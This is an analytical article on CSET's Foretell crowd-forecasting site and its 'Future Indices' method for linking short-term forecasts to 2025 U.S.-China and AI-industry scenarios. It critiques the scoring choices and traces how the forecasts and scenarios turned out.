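# CSET Foretell's "Future Indices": Linking Crowd Forecasts to Policy Scenarios, and What Became of the Project

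## What Foretell was and the problem it tried to solve

Foretell was a public forecasting website that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University in Washington, opened in June 2020. Volunteers used it to make numerical forecasts about near-term developments in technology and security, such as the next year's trade between the United States and China or the Pentagon's spending on artificial intelligence research contracts. That October, *Future Indices*, a paper by three CSET staff members (Page, Aiken and Murdick, 2020), described how to turn many such forecasts into evidence about the much larger question of what the world of technology and security policy would look like in 2025. The University of Maryland took over the site in 2022, followed by the RAND Corporation in 2024. By August 2026, a notice on the site announced its closure.

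### Crowd forecasting and the Brier score

Crowd forecasting means asking many people for probabilities or numerical estimates of future events and combining their answers, most simply by averaging them. ARLIS, the Maryland laboratory that later ran the site, gives an example in its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) about using crowdsourced forecasting to “augment collective intelligence”*. Three people put the probability that the 2022 Olympics will be canceled at 80, 65 and 90 percent, so the crowd forecast is the mean, about 78 percent.

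The Games went ahead, so this imaginary crowd would have done badly. The Brier score measures how badly. Mellers, McCoy and colleagues (2023), in *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*, build it from squared differences between the forecast probability and what happened, counting 1 for an event that occurred and 0 for one that did not. The three individuals would score 0.64, 0.42 and 0.81, and the crowd 0.61. Lower is better. A fence-sitter who answers 50 percent to everything gets 0.25 every time, as University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* works out, so all three people and their average would have done better to shrug. (Some sites add up the squared errors for both "yes" and "no", which doubles all these figures and changes nobody's rank.)

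The crowd's 0.61 is slightly better than the average of the three individual scores, 0.62. This always happens when people disagree, because the squared error of a mean equals the mean of the squared errors minus the variance of the forecasts. The crowd can still easily score worse than its best member, here the person who said 65 percent. Averaging does little when everyone errs in the same direction, which fits Mellers and colleagues' finding that the gain from averaging in real tournaments came almost entirely from canceling noise.

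The score also rewards honesty. Someone who believes an event has probability p but reports q can expect a score of p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which is smallest when q equals p. The University of Pennsylvania psychologist Philip Tetlock gave this as the reason for using the score, saying that forecasters who inflate or deflate their probabilities for show lose accuracy (Tetlock 2015, *Edge Master Class 2015*).

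### The ACE tournament

Much of the case for crowd forecasting in government rests on one large experiment, the Aggregative Contingent Estimation program (ACE). IARPA, the research arm of the U.S. intelligence agencies, planned ACE to run from 2010 to 2014, and the forecasting competitions ran from 2011 to 2015. IARPA wanted to know which ways of eliciting, weighting and combining many people's judgments gave the most accurate forecasts, so it paid five university-based teams to compete on the same questions. The questions were about political, economic and military events and typically resolved within a year. One was whether Turkey would release the imprisoned Kurdish leader Abdullah Öcalan before April 1, 2013. Thousands of people made over a million forecasts, according to *Mathematically aggregating experts’ predictions of possible futures*.

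The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won in all four years. IARPA had hoped that the teams would beat a plain average of the crowd by 20 percent in the first year and 50 percent in the fourth, and Tetlock says his team passed the fourth-year mark in the first. The team combined several methods. It tested volunteers for reasoning ability and open-mindedness and trained some of them, which improved accuracy by 6 to 11 percent a year. It put people in groups of 10 to 15, and placed the most accurate 2 percent in elite groups of "superforecasters". It then gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and pushed the weighted average away from 50 percent, so that 70 percent might become 90. This last step makes sense when forecasters hold different evidence, because a plain average understates what they know together. It did not help with the superforecasters,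 who had already pooled what they knew.

This success has two limits. The first is that the most famous claim about it, that the best volunteers did about 30 percent better than intelligence analysts with access to classified information, is hard to check. In 2015 Tetlock attributed a claim of that kind to a newspaper column by David Ignatius, who had relied on classified sources, and the comparison there was with a prediction market inside the intelligence community. The second is that accuracy fades with time. Scoblic and Tetlock (2020) concede in *A Better Crystal Ball*, an article for *Foreign Affairs*, that when even the best forecasters look three to five years ahead, their performance becomes hard to tell from random guessing.

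Jason Matheny also connects ACE and Foretell. He introduced ACE to prospective bidders while at IARPA, using the slide deck *Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE)* (2010), and later founded CSET.

### Small questions and big ones

To score a forecast, someone must be able to tell later whether it came true. Forecasters use a "clairvoyance test", which says that a clairvoyant should be able to answer the question without asking what it means. In Scoblic and Tetlock's example, "Will I fall in love?" fails and "Will I marry Jane Smith by this time next year?" passes. A question about whether a skirmish with the Chinese navy in the South China Sea will kill at least two Americans by December 31 also passes. But policymakers mostly want to know how far China will threaten American interests over the coming decades, and nobody can define "threaten" or "interests" precisely enough for that question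 to pass.

Tetlock, Mellers and Scoblic wrote in *Bringing probability judgments into policy debates via forecasting tournaments* (2017) that "the specificity required to make questions rigorously resolvable precludes asking 'big' questions," a line Page and colleagues later quoted. Tetlock had described this problem in 2015 as a trade-off between rigor and relevance. He admitted that one can't learn very much about the eurozone's survival from Spanish bond yields.

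Tetlock's remedy was the question cluster, a set of short-term questions that can each be scored and that each reveal a little about one large question. To learn whether China was becoming more aggressive, one might ask about interference with U.S. naval forces, clashes with Japan around disputed islands, fishing rights, drone sales and defense spending. He also sketched a way to weigh the answers. People on each side of a debate say in advance how likely each event would be if their own view were right, and the ratio of the two probabilities determines how much the event should change an onlooker's mind.

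If the hawks give a clash with Japan a 30 percent chance within the year and the doves give it 10 percent, an onlooker who initially thinks each side equally likely to be right should put the hawks' chance of being right at 75 percent after a clash, but still at about 44 percent after a year without one. One question seldom provides much evidence about which side is right, and the most likely outcome usually provides the least. Several questions can provide more if they do not all measure the same thing. Counting five symptoms of one quarrel as five separate pieces of evidence would make the onlooker overconfident.

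The political scientist Margaret Levi raised a deeper doubt when Tetlock presented the idea in 2015. She said each event in a cluster might be a brief response to a local provocation, and that even together the events might not mean China had become more aggressive. Tetlock agreed. He claimed only that the answers would strengthen one side of a debate, and said nobody had yet tried clusters on a large, systematic scale.

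Each cluster needs a large question to inform, and *A Better Crystal Ball* proposed taking those questions from scenario planning, the practice of describing several different futures in order to prepare for them. Scenario planning developed at RAND after the Second World War, when Herman Kahn, frustrated with attempts to calculate nuclear strategy from data that did not exist, began inventing case histories instead. Businesses later standardized the method. Planners choose two important uncertainties, take the extremes of each, and describe the four futures that result. They use these scenarios to stop people from assuming that the future will resemble the present, not to predict what will happen.

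Scoblic and Tetlock saw two weaknesses in using scenarios alone. First, a government can hardly plan equally for every scenario. A RAND study of Chinese strategy, for instance, ended with four: a triumphant, an ascendant, a stagnant and an imploding China. Second, a vivid story feels more probable than a bare one, although each added detail makes it less probable. People may rate a war with China that starts in the Taiwan Strait as more likely than a war with China from any cause. Forecasts could correct both weaknesses if each scenario came with its own cluster of questions. For "Triumphant China", they suggested asking whether China would control the Taiwanese-held island of Itu Aba at the end of 2020, whether Chinese growth would exceed ten percent in 2023, and when China's state broadcaster would overtake Voice of America among African audiences. If the forecasts in a cluster all start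 to move in the same direction, strategists have reason to reconsider before any of the events has occurred, whereas the intelligence agencies' older lists of warning signs required someone to notice an event once it was under way.

This is a good argument, but Scoblic and Tetlock offered no test of it, and their own examples suggest a problem. By 2020, Chinese growth above ten percent in 2023 was so unlikely that a "no" would barely have helped distinguish a triumphant China from an ascendant one. Most of the difficulty is in choosing questions that separate the scenarios, and people make that choice using judgment that no tournament has scored.

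### The site

Foretell was already running when that article appeared. Page and colleagues trace their approach to a paper Tetlock wrote for IARPA in 2017, and they describe their method as a simplified version of his. They skipped the likelihood ratios and looked at how far the crowd's forecasts departed from past trends.

CSET's *Introducing Foretell* (2020), dated June 8, presents the site as a pilot project and gives the pandemic as the reason for starting it then. Experts were making striking and contradictory predictions about a new cold war, a brittle Chinese state, and homes that would permanently double as schools, gyms and doctors' offices. CSET wanted to connect claims like these to things it could measure. A scenario describes some part of the world three to seven years ahead. A predictor is a trend that would point toward that scenario, such as rising U.S.-China tensions. A metric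 is a published number or observable event, due within three to 18 months, that stands in for the predictor. Every question on the site was a metric. CSET's analysts and outside contributors wrote the scenarios, including one in July 2020 by Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, about pandemic surveillance strengthening authoritarian governments.

Michael Page, a research fellow, led the project. Dewey Murdick was CSET's director of data science at the time, a post that Catherine Aiken later held. Cultivate Labs, a forecasting software company, built and maintained the platform and helped recruit forecasters. Neither the launch post nor *Future Indices* names a funder for the pilot. The foundation Open Philanthropy funded the successor program, INFER, according to INFER's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2022), but that does not establish who funded Foretell.

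A forecaster who opened a question saw the crowd's current forecast and, where CSET had them, past values of the metric. Forecasters answered yes-or-no questions with a probability and questions about quantities by dividing 100 percent among several ranges. One question asked how much money U.S. technology startups would raise in the second half of 2021, with five ranges running from under $13 billion to over $25 billion. At one point the crowd put 48 percent on the middle range, $17 billion to $21 billion, and 28 percent on the next one up. The site could also summarize such a forecast as a single figure. On the same question for the second half of 2020, the crowd's mean forecast was $19.35 billion. Some questions came in conditional pairs. For example, forecasters estimated what share of O visas, which go to people of extraordinary ability, Chinese nationals would receive if Donald Trump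 won the 2020 election, and what share they would receive if Joe Biden won.

People could revise their forecasts as often as they liked, set reminders to do so, and join teams. INFER's August 2022 guide, which covers the successor site on the same company's platform, gives more detail. Forecasters gave a written rationale with each probability, and leaderboards ranked them by how their Brier scores compared with the crowd's. The crowd forecast began as a plain mean, the baseline that the Good Judgment Project had beaten by a wide margin in ACE, but INFER planned to give more weight to accurate forecasters over time.

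By October 2020 about 1,000 people had registered, most of them graduate students in relevant fields. Fewer took part. In *The Making of a Top Forecaster*, Vanessa Pineda (2020) of Cultivate Labs counted a little over 500 people with accuracy scores, on 20 resolved questions, by mid-November. Pineda interviewed some of those in the top one or two percent and found that none specialized in the subjects they were forecasting. One was a master's student in computer science at Virginia Tech who had never forecast before. The leader was Nuño Sempere, a programmer and hobbyist with experience of similar tournaments, who met two teammates every Sunday to debate two questions that each had researched alone. All the interviewees described much the same routine. They started from how often similar events had happened before, adjusted for the case at hand, and then kept updating in small steps.

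Twenty questions are too few to separate skill from luck with much confidence, and Pineda wrote that Foretell was still a long way from identifying superforecasters. CSET nevertheless began selecting forecasters based on their scores. In April 2021, at the start of the site's second season, it recruited 50 "pro forecasters" and gave them training and a monthly payment. Most had scored well on at least ten questions in the first season. Pineda (2021) says in *Foretell’s Pro Forecasters Gear Up for Season 02* that the project kept a few places for people with strong records on other forecasting sites.

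## How the Future Indices brief turned forecasts into a signal about 2025

Page and colleagues began with two uncertainties: whether tensions between the United States and China would rise or fall, and whether the U.S. AI industry would boom or decline. Combining them gives four possible worlds in 2025. The brief kept the three that Aiken and Page had sketched in *Three Possible 2025 Worlds that Should Inform Policy Today* (June 2020).

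"Tense Economic-Security Balance" combines rising tensions with a booming AI industry. The two countries clash in the South China Sea and raise their defense budgets. Demand for automation after the pandemic enriches technology companies, which increasingly resist security limits on hiring and trade. In "Virtually Integrated", tensions ease and the industry booms. The economy rebounds after a rough 2020, and companies that began hiring remotely during the pandemic end up with global workforces. In "Domestic & Securitized", tensions rise, the economy never recovers, and the two countries decouple almost completely. Private investors stop funding speculative AI projects as defense funding grows.

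In the missing fourth world, tensions fall and the AI industry declines. In June, Aiken and Page left it out because its most likely cause would be an "AI winter", a slump in AI research and funding that would make AI matter less to security. In October, Page and colleagues instead said that they had consulted experts and judged this world unlikely. The June reason is easier to defend, because the October one relies on an unscored expert judgment about the world five years ahead, the kind of prediction Foretell was supposed to check.

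The three worlds call for different policies. For example, export controls play a different role when the AI industry is spread across borders, and immigration policy changes when engineers can work from anywhere.

### From scenarios to metrics

The first of the method's five steps is to list each scenario's predictors. Aiken and Page named seven or eight per scenario, but they had no metric for some, such as public interest in automation, and asked readers for suggestions. The October brief used five predictors.

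The second step is to find metrics for each predictor. CSET had said at the launch that no single metric fully captures a predictor, so each should have several. The brief used four for U.S.-China tensions: trade in goods, the share of O visas going to Chinese nationals, the percentage of Americans with an unfavorable view of China, and the number of times Japan sent up fighters against Chinese military aircraft. Two of the five predictors had only one metric each.

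In the third step, CSET collected each metric's past values, showed them to the crowd and asked for forecasts.

### Measuring the departure from trend

The fourth step compares the crowd's forecast with a computer's projection from past values alone. Page and colleagues made theirs with "AAA ETS", a form of exponential smoothing. The simplest form of exponential smoothing averages past values, reducing the weight by a constant factor at each step back in time. If the factor is one half, the latest value gets half the total weight, the one before it a quarter, and the one before that an eighth.

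The AAA form has a running estimate of the series' level, another of its slope, and a third of any seasonal pattern. The letters stand for additive error, trend and seasonality, as SpreadsheetWeb's *Excel FORECAST.ETS.CONFINT Function* explains, which means that the algorithm adds the parts together instead of multiplying them. For yearly figures there is no season to repeat, so the arithmetic is short:

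- new level = α × latest value + (1 − α) × (old level + old slope)
- new slope = β × (new level − old level) + (1 − β) × old slope
- projection h years ahead = level + h × slope

The constants α and β, between 0 and 1, set how quickly the estimates respond to new data. The algorithm also produces a 95 percent confidence interval around each projection, which is wider when the historical data are more erratic.

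The brief's main example is U.S.-China trade. It came to $560 billion in 2019, which was $109 billion below the projection of $669 billion. To put metrics with different units and different volatility on one scale, Page and colleagues divided the gap by the size of the interval:

trend departure = (value − historical projection) ÷ size of the 95 percent confidence interval

The 2019 interval was $71 billion, and 109 ÷ 71 is 1.5. For 2021, the crowd forecast $505 billion, which was $142 billion below the projection. The interval was now $156 billion, so the score was only 0.9. The gap in dollars had grown, but the history now included the strange year of 2019, and that widened the interval. (Strictly, both scores are negative. Page and colleagues flipped the sign where necessary, so that a positive number always means movement in the direction of the predictor, in this case toward more tension.)

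The projections also show roughly how the algorithm handled the 2019 shock. They were $622 billion for 2020 and $647 billion for 2021. If the algorithm ran on yearly data, its slope was about $25 billion a year and its estimated level at the end of 2019 was about $597 billion. It therefore treated about two-thirds of the 2019 shortfall as lasting and the rest as noise, then projected renewed growth.

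The "size" of an interval is ambiguous, which affects how to read every score. It could mean the interval's full width or half of that, the distance from the projection to either edge. A score of 1 is at the edge of the expected range if size means half the width, but far outside the range if it means the full width. In the second case, a score of 0.5 is at the edge.

The ordinary meaning of "size" favors the full width of the interval, but other evidence suggests half the width. Microsoft uses the label "AAA" in *FORECAST.ETS function*, its guide to forecasting in Excel, and the companion function for intervals returns a "radius", or half the width, according to Microsoft's *FORECAST.ETS.CONFINT function*. Page and colleagues did not name the software they used, however. CSET's follow-up, *Crowd Outperforms Projections from Historical Data in Early Results*, classed departures as "large"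 when they exceeded 100 percent of the interval, which is a more natural threshold if 100 percent is the edge. This evidence doesn't settle the question, but the model that Page and colleagues posted on GitHub should contain the answer.

On the half-width reading, the crowd's 2021 trade forecast was just inside the range expected from the historical data, but on the full-width reading it was nearly twice as far from the projection as the range's edge.

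### The October 2020 results

The fifth step is to aggregate the scores. For U.S.-China tensions, the four scores were 0.9, 1.1, 0.5 and 0, and their simple average is 0.6. Page and colleagues also calculated a weighted average for someone who thinks trade is especially important and the Japanese flights are unimportant. With weights of 50 percent for trade, 20 percent each for visas and public opinion, and 10 percent for the flights, the score is 0.45 + 0.22 + 0.10 + 0, or about 0.8.

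The full results were as follows. "For" means that the crowd's forecasts moved in the direction that the scenario requires.

| Predictor | Metrics and their trend departures | Average | Domestic & Securitized | Virtually Integrated | Tense Economic-Security Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Increasing U.S.-China tensions | Decreasing trade 0.9; decreasing Chinese O visas 1.1; unfavorable views of China 0.5; Chinese incursions into Japanese airspace 0 | 0.6 | For | Against | For |
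| Increasing Defense Department AI R&D | Contracts 0.4; grants 0 | 0.2 | For | Against | For |
| Increasing commercial AI R&D | Big tech revenue 0.3; private tech fundraising 0.3; machine learning job postings 0 | 0.2 | Against | For | For |
| Increasing skilled-labor migration | Big tech H-1B visas −0.3 | −0.3 | For | Against | Not a predictor |
| Increasing remote tech economy | Remote software engineer jobs 5.2 | 5.2 | Against | For | Not a predictor |

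Page and colleagues read this as showing Domestic & Securitized and Tense Economic-Security Balance close together, with Virtually Integrated behind. They cited rising tensions and defense spending, which fit both leading scenarios, and said commercial investment mildly favored Tense Economic-Security Balance. They expected later questions about globalization and about friction between the Pentagon and industry to help distinguish the two.

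Page and colleagues' conclusion depends on setting aside the largest number in the table, the one for remote jobs, which they did not mention when explaining it. If each scenario's scores are added up, counting as positive where they fit and negative where they conflict, Virtually Integrated is well ahead with 4.3, followed by the Tense world with 1.0 and Domestic & Securitized with −4.3. Without remote jobs, the totals are −0.9, 1.0 and 0.9, which matches the close contest they described.

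There may be good reasons to set it aside. Remote work had just jumped because of the pandemic. *Tech Jobs are Going Remote; UK Leads the Way* (Page, 2020) reported that the remote share of software engineering postings nearly doubled between the first and second quarters of 2020, from 2.6 to 5.1 percent. Since the share had previously been low and probably steady, almost any forecast that took the pandemic seriously would get a very high score. But the brief has no rule for capping or discounting such a score.

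CSET later voided the question behind the 5.2 because the graph on the site had shown the third-quarter share as 11.6 percent instead of 8.4, as CSET explained in *What percentage of software engineer job postings* (2020). That mistake cannot account for the score, because the wrong figure went up on October 20 and the brief had come out the day before, according to Axios' *How crowd forecasting can predict the future* (2020).

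### Above trend is not the same as increasing

The table uses the labels "increasing" and "decreasing", but the scores measure distance from a projection. A metric can rise and still fall short of its projection, or stay flat and end up above a projection that was falling.

The share of Americans with an unfavorable view of China jumped to 73 percent between 2018 and 2020, after ranging from 40 to 47 percent in earlier years. According to CSET's *Forecasting the Election's Effect on American Opinion of China*, the crowd expected it to stay at about 73 percent in 2021, but the brief lists unfavorable views as "increasing", with a score of 0.5. The brief also labels trade "decreasing", although the crowd expected it to grow slightly, from $491 billion in 2020 to $505 billion in 2021.

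The visa metric is even less clear, because its score draws on two questions, each conditional on a different outcome of the 2020 election. Chinese nationals had received 4.3 percent of O visas in fiscal year 2020. *Forecasting the Election's Effect on "Extraordinary" Chinese Talent in the United States* (Page, 2020) reported that the crowd expected the share to fall to 3.5 percent if Trump won and rise to 4.5 percent if Biden did. The brief gives a single score of 1.1 for "decreasing" visas and does not explain how that score combines the two forecasts.

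Trend departure can still serve as a measure of surprise, which is how Page and colleagues described it. They wanted a signal that should make an analyst stop and reconsider. But scenarios describe where the world ends up, and a trend can lead there without any surprise. If defense spending on AI keeps climbing at the same pace it has for years, its trend departure is zero, even though the Pentagon's role in AI is growing just as the Domestic & Securitized scenario requires.

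### Judgment in the metrics, weights and answer ranges

The choice of what counts as a measure of tension matters as much as the forecasts. With the same four scores, different weights could put the tensions predictor anywhere from 0 to 1.1. Japan's fighter flights primarily measure friction between China and Japan, according to the background note in RAND Forecasting Initiative's *How many times will the Japanese Air Force respond to threats* (2020), a question from the site archived by RAND. Leaving the flights out would raise the average from 0.6 to 0.8.

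The defense predictor has a similar problem. For contracts, CSET used Bloomberg Government's classification of the AI market (RAND Forecasting Initiative, *How much will the U.S. Department of Defense spend on AI research*, 2020). For grants, it searched abstracts for "artificial intelligence" or "machine learning" (CSET, *How much will the U.S. Department of Defense spend on AI grants*, 2020), which would miss a neural network project whose abstract used neither phrase. Contracts in the second half of 2020 turned out to be worth roughly ten times as much as grants, but the two were weighted equally. Weighting them by dollar value would have nearly doubled the predictor's score, from 0.2 to almost 0.4.

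CSET designed some metrics carefully. O visas to Chinese nationals fell 60 percent in fiscal year 2020, but O visas to everyone fell 50 percent, and Page suspected this was mostly because of the pandemic. CSET removed most of the pandemic's effect by asking about the Chinese share of O visas instead of the number. The trade metric has no such correction, though the pandemic cut trade too. A shipment canceled because a factory closed is weak evidence of hostility between governments.

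The trade question also gave the crowd data from 2020, which the projection did not use. In a note preserved in RAND Forecasting Initiative's *What will total U.S. trade volume with China* (2020), CSET told forecasters that trade for the first eight months of 2020 was $332 billion, on pace for $498 billion over the year. The crowd's 2020 forecast of $491 billion was close to that extrapolation, so a more recent baseline would have produced most of the year's "departure" without a crowd.

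The answer ranges may also have affected the forecasts. The middle range of the five was $480 billion to $560 billion, while the historical projection of $647 billion fell in the open-ended top range, above $640 billion. Anyone who thought the old trend would resume had to favor what looked like the extreme answer. In August 2021, Foretell's *Introducing Rolling Question Formats* announced a format that avoids this problem by asking for a single estimate and an 80 percent interval.

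Trend departure also leaves out the crowd's uncertainty. On the visa question, the crowd's 68 percent range was 2.1 to 5.0 percent under Trump and 2.9 to 6.0 percent under Biden. Both ranges include the 2020 figure of 4.3 percent, so the crowd was far from sure that the share would fall under either president, which a score of 1.1 does not show. Page and colleagues used only the point estimates and said they would look at the full distributions later in the pilot.

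### Do large departures survive technical choices?

Page and colleagues conceded that they had made many debatable technical choices, including the smoothing algorithm and the scaling. But they said they cared only about big changes, which should show up whatever choices they made.

The trade figures partly support them. In its follow-up, CSET used a 2020 projection of $635 billion, where the brief's numbers imply $622 billion. That difference changes the score by less than 0.1. The interval matters much more, because the one-year-ahead interval grew from $71 billion to $151 billion once the 2019 figure entered the data. The crowd forecast a $131 billion gap for 2020, which scores 0.9 against the new interval and would have scored 1.8 against the old one. So a single unusual year halves the score for the next. That may be acceptable in an alarm, since it has already gone off once, but it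 is a flaw in a guide to 2025, because a lasting collapse in trade would produce smaller and smaller scores.

The reply also applies only to large scores, while the brief's conclusion relies on small ones. When CSET later sorted metrics into categories, using cut-offs it called arbitrary, it counted anything below 0.3 as no departure from trend. If the same cut-off applied to predictors, neither defense nor commercial investment would count as a departure. Commercial investment was the only predictor in the table that pointed in opposite directions for the two leading scenarios.

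Small scores are also the easiest to manipulate. Page and colleagues acknowledged that forecasters might try to push the results toward a policy they favored, but thought the risk was best handled in concrete cases and was too small in the abstract to outweigh the benefits. They seem to have been right about the larger scores. The trade question eventually drew 69 forecasters. If seven of them had colluded and each lowered their estimate by $150 billion, a plain average would have dropped by about $15 billion and the score would have changed by 0.1, which hardly matters to a score of 0.9 but is half of a score of 0.2. The colluders would also have damaged their own accuracy records.

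### Why no scenario probabilities follow

Even perfect forecasts and uncontroversial weights would not show how likely each scenario is, because that also depends on how much more probable a given movement is in one scenario than in another. Tetlock's proposal included estimating this, but Page and colleagues left that step out.

Suppose a drop in trade as large as the one forecast has a 60 percent chance in a world heading for high tensions and a 20 percent chance in one heading for Virtually Integrated. Observing it would then triple the odds in favor of high tensions. But Aiken and Page's own description of Virtually Integrated includes a rough 2020. If the pandemic would depress trade on any path, the chances might be 60 and 50 percent, and the same departure from trend would raise the odds by only a fifth. Estimating how likely each scenario is also requires a starting probability for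 each, which the brief doesn't give.

Page and colleagues did not compute a score for each scenario. They said it was possible in principle, but that with so few metrics and predictors, a second round of aggregation would magnify the errors in selection and weighting without adding insight. That was wise, given how much the remote jobs figure affects the totals. But it fits poorly with their executive summary, where they call two of the outcomes "most likely". The table supports only a weaker claim, that on most of the chosen measures the crowd expected the near future to depart from trend in a direction that fits Virtually Integrated less well than the other scenarios.

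The method is better suited to the two uses that Page and colleagues proposed at the end of the brief. Analysts who disagree about China could use it to find out which measurable quantities they disagree about. And two officials who disagree about whether the world is heading for Domestic & Securitized might still agree on what to do if it is, and use dozens of regularly updated forecasts to decide when to reopen the question. This second use requires forecasts that are more accurate than the historical projection and a threshold that the officials choose before they see the scores, but it doesn't require scenario probabilities.

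## How the method did when tested and when applied to a live dispute

By March 2021, 16 of Foretell's metrics had known outcomes, and CSET checked whether the crowd had predicted departures from trend. For each metric, it measured how far the historical projection and the crowd's mean forecast were from the actual value, on the same scale it used for trend departure. CSET reported a mean error of 0.34 for the crowd and 0.56 for the projection (the same post later gives 0.55). The crowd was closer on eight metrics and the projection on three. CSET counted the other five as ties because the two errors differed by less than 0.1.

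### The 2020 trade forecast

CSET's worked example was U.S.-China trade in 2020. The projection was $635 billion, the crowd's mean forecast was $510 billion, and the actual figure was $560 billion. Dividing each error by the interval of $151 billion gives 0.5 for the projection (75 ÷ 151) and 0.3 for the crowd (50 ÷ 151), so the crowd's forecast counts as the better one.

However, the October brief gives trade for 2019 as $560 billion too, so a forecast of no change from the previous year would have beaten both the crowd and the algorithm. CSET did not test that baseline on this metric or any other. This matters because the algorithm extends a series' past slope, so it does badly whenever something that has been growing stalls, as many things did in 2020.

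The crowd's win also depends on which forecasts one uses. In October, Page and colleagues put the crowd forecast for 2020 at $491 billion and the implied projection at $622 billion. The crowd forecast missed by $69 billion and the projection by $62 billion, so the projection was slightly closer. By the time of the test, the crowd forecast had risen to $510 billion and the projection had moved further from the actual figure.

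CSET acknowledged part of this problem, warning that some questions had stayed open during the period they asked about, so forecasters might have used data from that period. Where the risk seemed high, it recalculated the crowd's forecast from an earlier date, and in the cases it checked, this made no material difference. It also warned that the sample was small and that the forecasts covered periods of different lengths.

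### The defense spending misses and the revised results

The post listed Defense Department spending on AI among the crowd's biggest misses. The crowd had expected both contracts and grants to be well above the projection, but CSET reported that both were below it. This was awkward because rising defense spending on AI was one of the two trends behind the brief's main finding.

CSET gives different numbers in a revised copy of the post. It puts the crowd's mean error at 0.28 and the projection's at 0.54, with nine wins for the crowd, two losses and five ties. The crowd's forecast for contracts is no longer a miss, because the revised copy puts contracts 0.4 above the projection, close to the 0.5 the crowd forecast.

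The likely reason is that the contract data arrived late. CSET published the test on March 23, 2021, but the contracts question did not resolve until April 26, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's archive. The total was between $400 million and $500 million, the range the crowd had rated most likely, at 35 percent. CSET allowed 90 days for the figures to come in on a later question that used the same vendor's data, archived as RAND Forecasting Initiative's *How will the combined annual dollar amount of DoD contracts* (2021).

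Forecasters still missed on grants, expecting $94.6 million on average when the total was $41.3 million, according to figures CSET gave them when it asked about the following year. The revised table nonetheless lists the crowd and the projection as tied, each with an error of 0.3. For a $53 million error to score only 0.3, the interval must have been around $180 million, nearly twice the forecast. The series was so erratic that a forecast more than double the actual total could still get a respectable score. CSET later voided the follow-up question because the vendor had back-filled old data, so the 2020 total may also have been incomplete when CSET scored it.

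Averaging the revised results for contracts and grants gives a value of about zero for the defense predictor, compared with 0.2 in the brief. So the crowd was right about contracts, but the outcomes did not support the brief's claim that defense AI spending as a whole would rise above trend.

### How good was the crowd as an alarm?

Page and colleagues wanted a warning system. The revised table lists all 16 metrics, so readers can check how often the crowd's warnings were right, which CSET did not report. By CSET's cut-off of 0.3 for a departure from trend, the crowd gave eight warnings, and all eight metrics departed from trend in the direction the crowd expected. The crowd missed departures in four other metrics, all of which fell below their projections: defense grants, fundraising by private technology companies, and two measures of facial recognition (funding for companies and negative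 media coverage).

This is probably the best evidence for the method. The crowd also correctly predicted the direction of the five biggest surprises, though it underestimated the size of four. The largest surprise, the share of software engineering jobs open to remote work, accounts for about a third of the crowd's total advantage over the projection. Without it, the crowd still leads by roughly 0.28 to 0.47.

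If the crowd and the projection were equally good, the crowd would win at least nine of the 11 decided contests by chance about 3 percent of the time, and at least eight, the original tally, about 11 percent of the time. Both figures assume that the metrics were independent, but the pandemic hit most of them at once. The crowd also had a large advantage over the algorithm in the summer of 2020 because people could read the news, and that advantage might be much smaller in a quieter year.

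### What happened to the longer forecasts

Goods trade between the two countries reached $657.4 billion in 2021, according to the Congressional Research Service (2022), using Census Bureau data. The crowd forecast in the brief, $505 billion, was $152 billion too low. The implied historical projection of $647 billion missed by only about $10 billion, and even a forecast of no change from 2019 would have been closer than the crowd's.

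The crowd barely corrected its forecast before the question closed in March 2021. According to the RAND Forecasting Initiative, the crowd gave the correct range, above $640 billion, a 9 percent chance. It underestimated trade again for 2022, putting 56 percent on $525 billion to $650 billion and 30 percent on the next range up, which the initiative recorded as the outcome.

If the actual 2021 trade figure replaces the crowd's forecast in the brief's table, the score for U.S.-China tensions drops from 0.6 to 0.4. But trade was a poor proxy for tension over a year or two, so the lower score is weak evidence that tensions were lower than the crowd had thought. The Congressional Research Service described growing risks to American commercial ties with China in the same period, even as some U.S. firms increased their exposure.

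### Which of the three worlds arrived

Of the three scenarios, Tense Economic-Security Balance, in which rivalry with China grows alongside a booming AI industry, most resembles 2025 and 2026. U.S. imports from China fell by nearly 30 percent in 2025 and exports to China by about 26 percent, according to Cal State Fullerton (2026). The Bureau of Economic Analysis figures in USAFacts' *What is the value of US trade* add up to $496 billion in goods and services trade between the two countries. Trade therefore fell to about the level the crowd had forecast, but four years late. Investment in AI has meanwhile boomed, which rules out Domestic & Securitized. The friction between the Pentagon and the AI industry in Tense Economic-Security Balance has also appeared. In September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. The dispute began when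 the company sought assurances that the military would not use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans.

The brief had named this scenario as one of the two most likely. But there were only three scenarios, so picking two at random would have included the right one two times in three. The trade war had also been running since 2018, so rising tension was easy to guess in 2020 without an index.

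More importantly, the forecasts that fed the index do not explain how the actual scenario came about. Trade returned to its old trend in 2021 and stayed high in 2022. Commercial investment in AI was the only predictor that separated the two leading scenarios, and in the March 2021 test its three metrics came in slightly below their projections, by an average of 0.2. Taken at face value, those readings favored Domestic & Securitized, the wrong scenario, though some covered earlier quarters than the brief's forecasts. The index therefore reached the right answer through wrong or irrelevant components, which gives little reason to trust its next answer.

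### The Pentagon and Silicon Valley

CSET's second attempt to connect forecasts to a large question started from an existing disagreement rather than from scenarios. In 2018, Google employees protested their company's work for the Defense Department, and people in technology and defense had argued since then about how serious the rift was. In *Wisdom of the Crowd as Arbiter of Expert Disagreement*, Page (2021) asked how the relationship between the two sectors would change over the next five years, and used crowd forecasts to help settle the argument.

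Page surveyed 17 "stakeholders" from defense, industry and academia. Those who agreed to be named included employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Palantir and the defense technology company Anduril, as well as two CSET staff members. Ten of the 17 expected the relationship to improve. Five expected it to stay the same and two expected it to get worse, and Page combined these seven into one group.

In interviews, Page asked what a better relationship would look like and what might cause it to turn out better or worse than expected. The answers produced two outcome measures: contracts between the Pentagon and Silicon Valley, and the Pentagon's access to people with technical skills. They also produced six factors that might affect the relationship:

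- Chinese military aggression
- Chinese technological capabilities
- the strength of the U.S. tech sector
- U.S. political polarization
- distrust of the military and government
- protests in Silicon Valley

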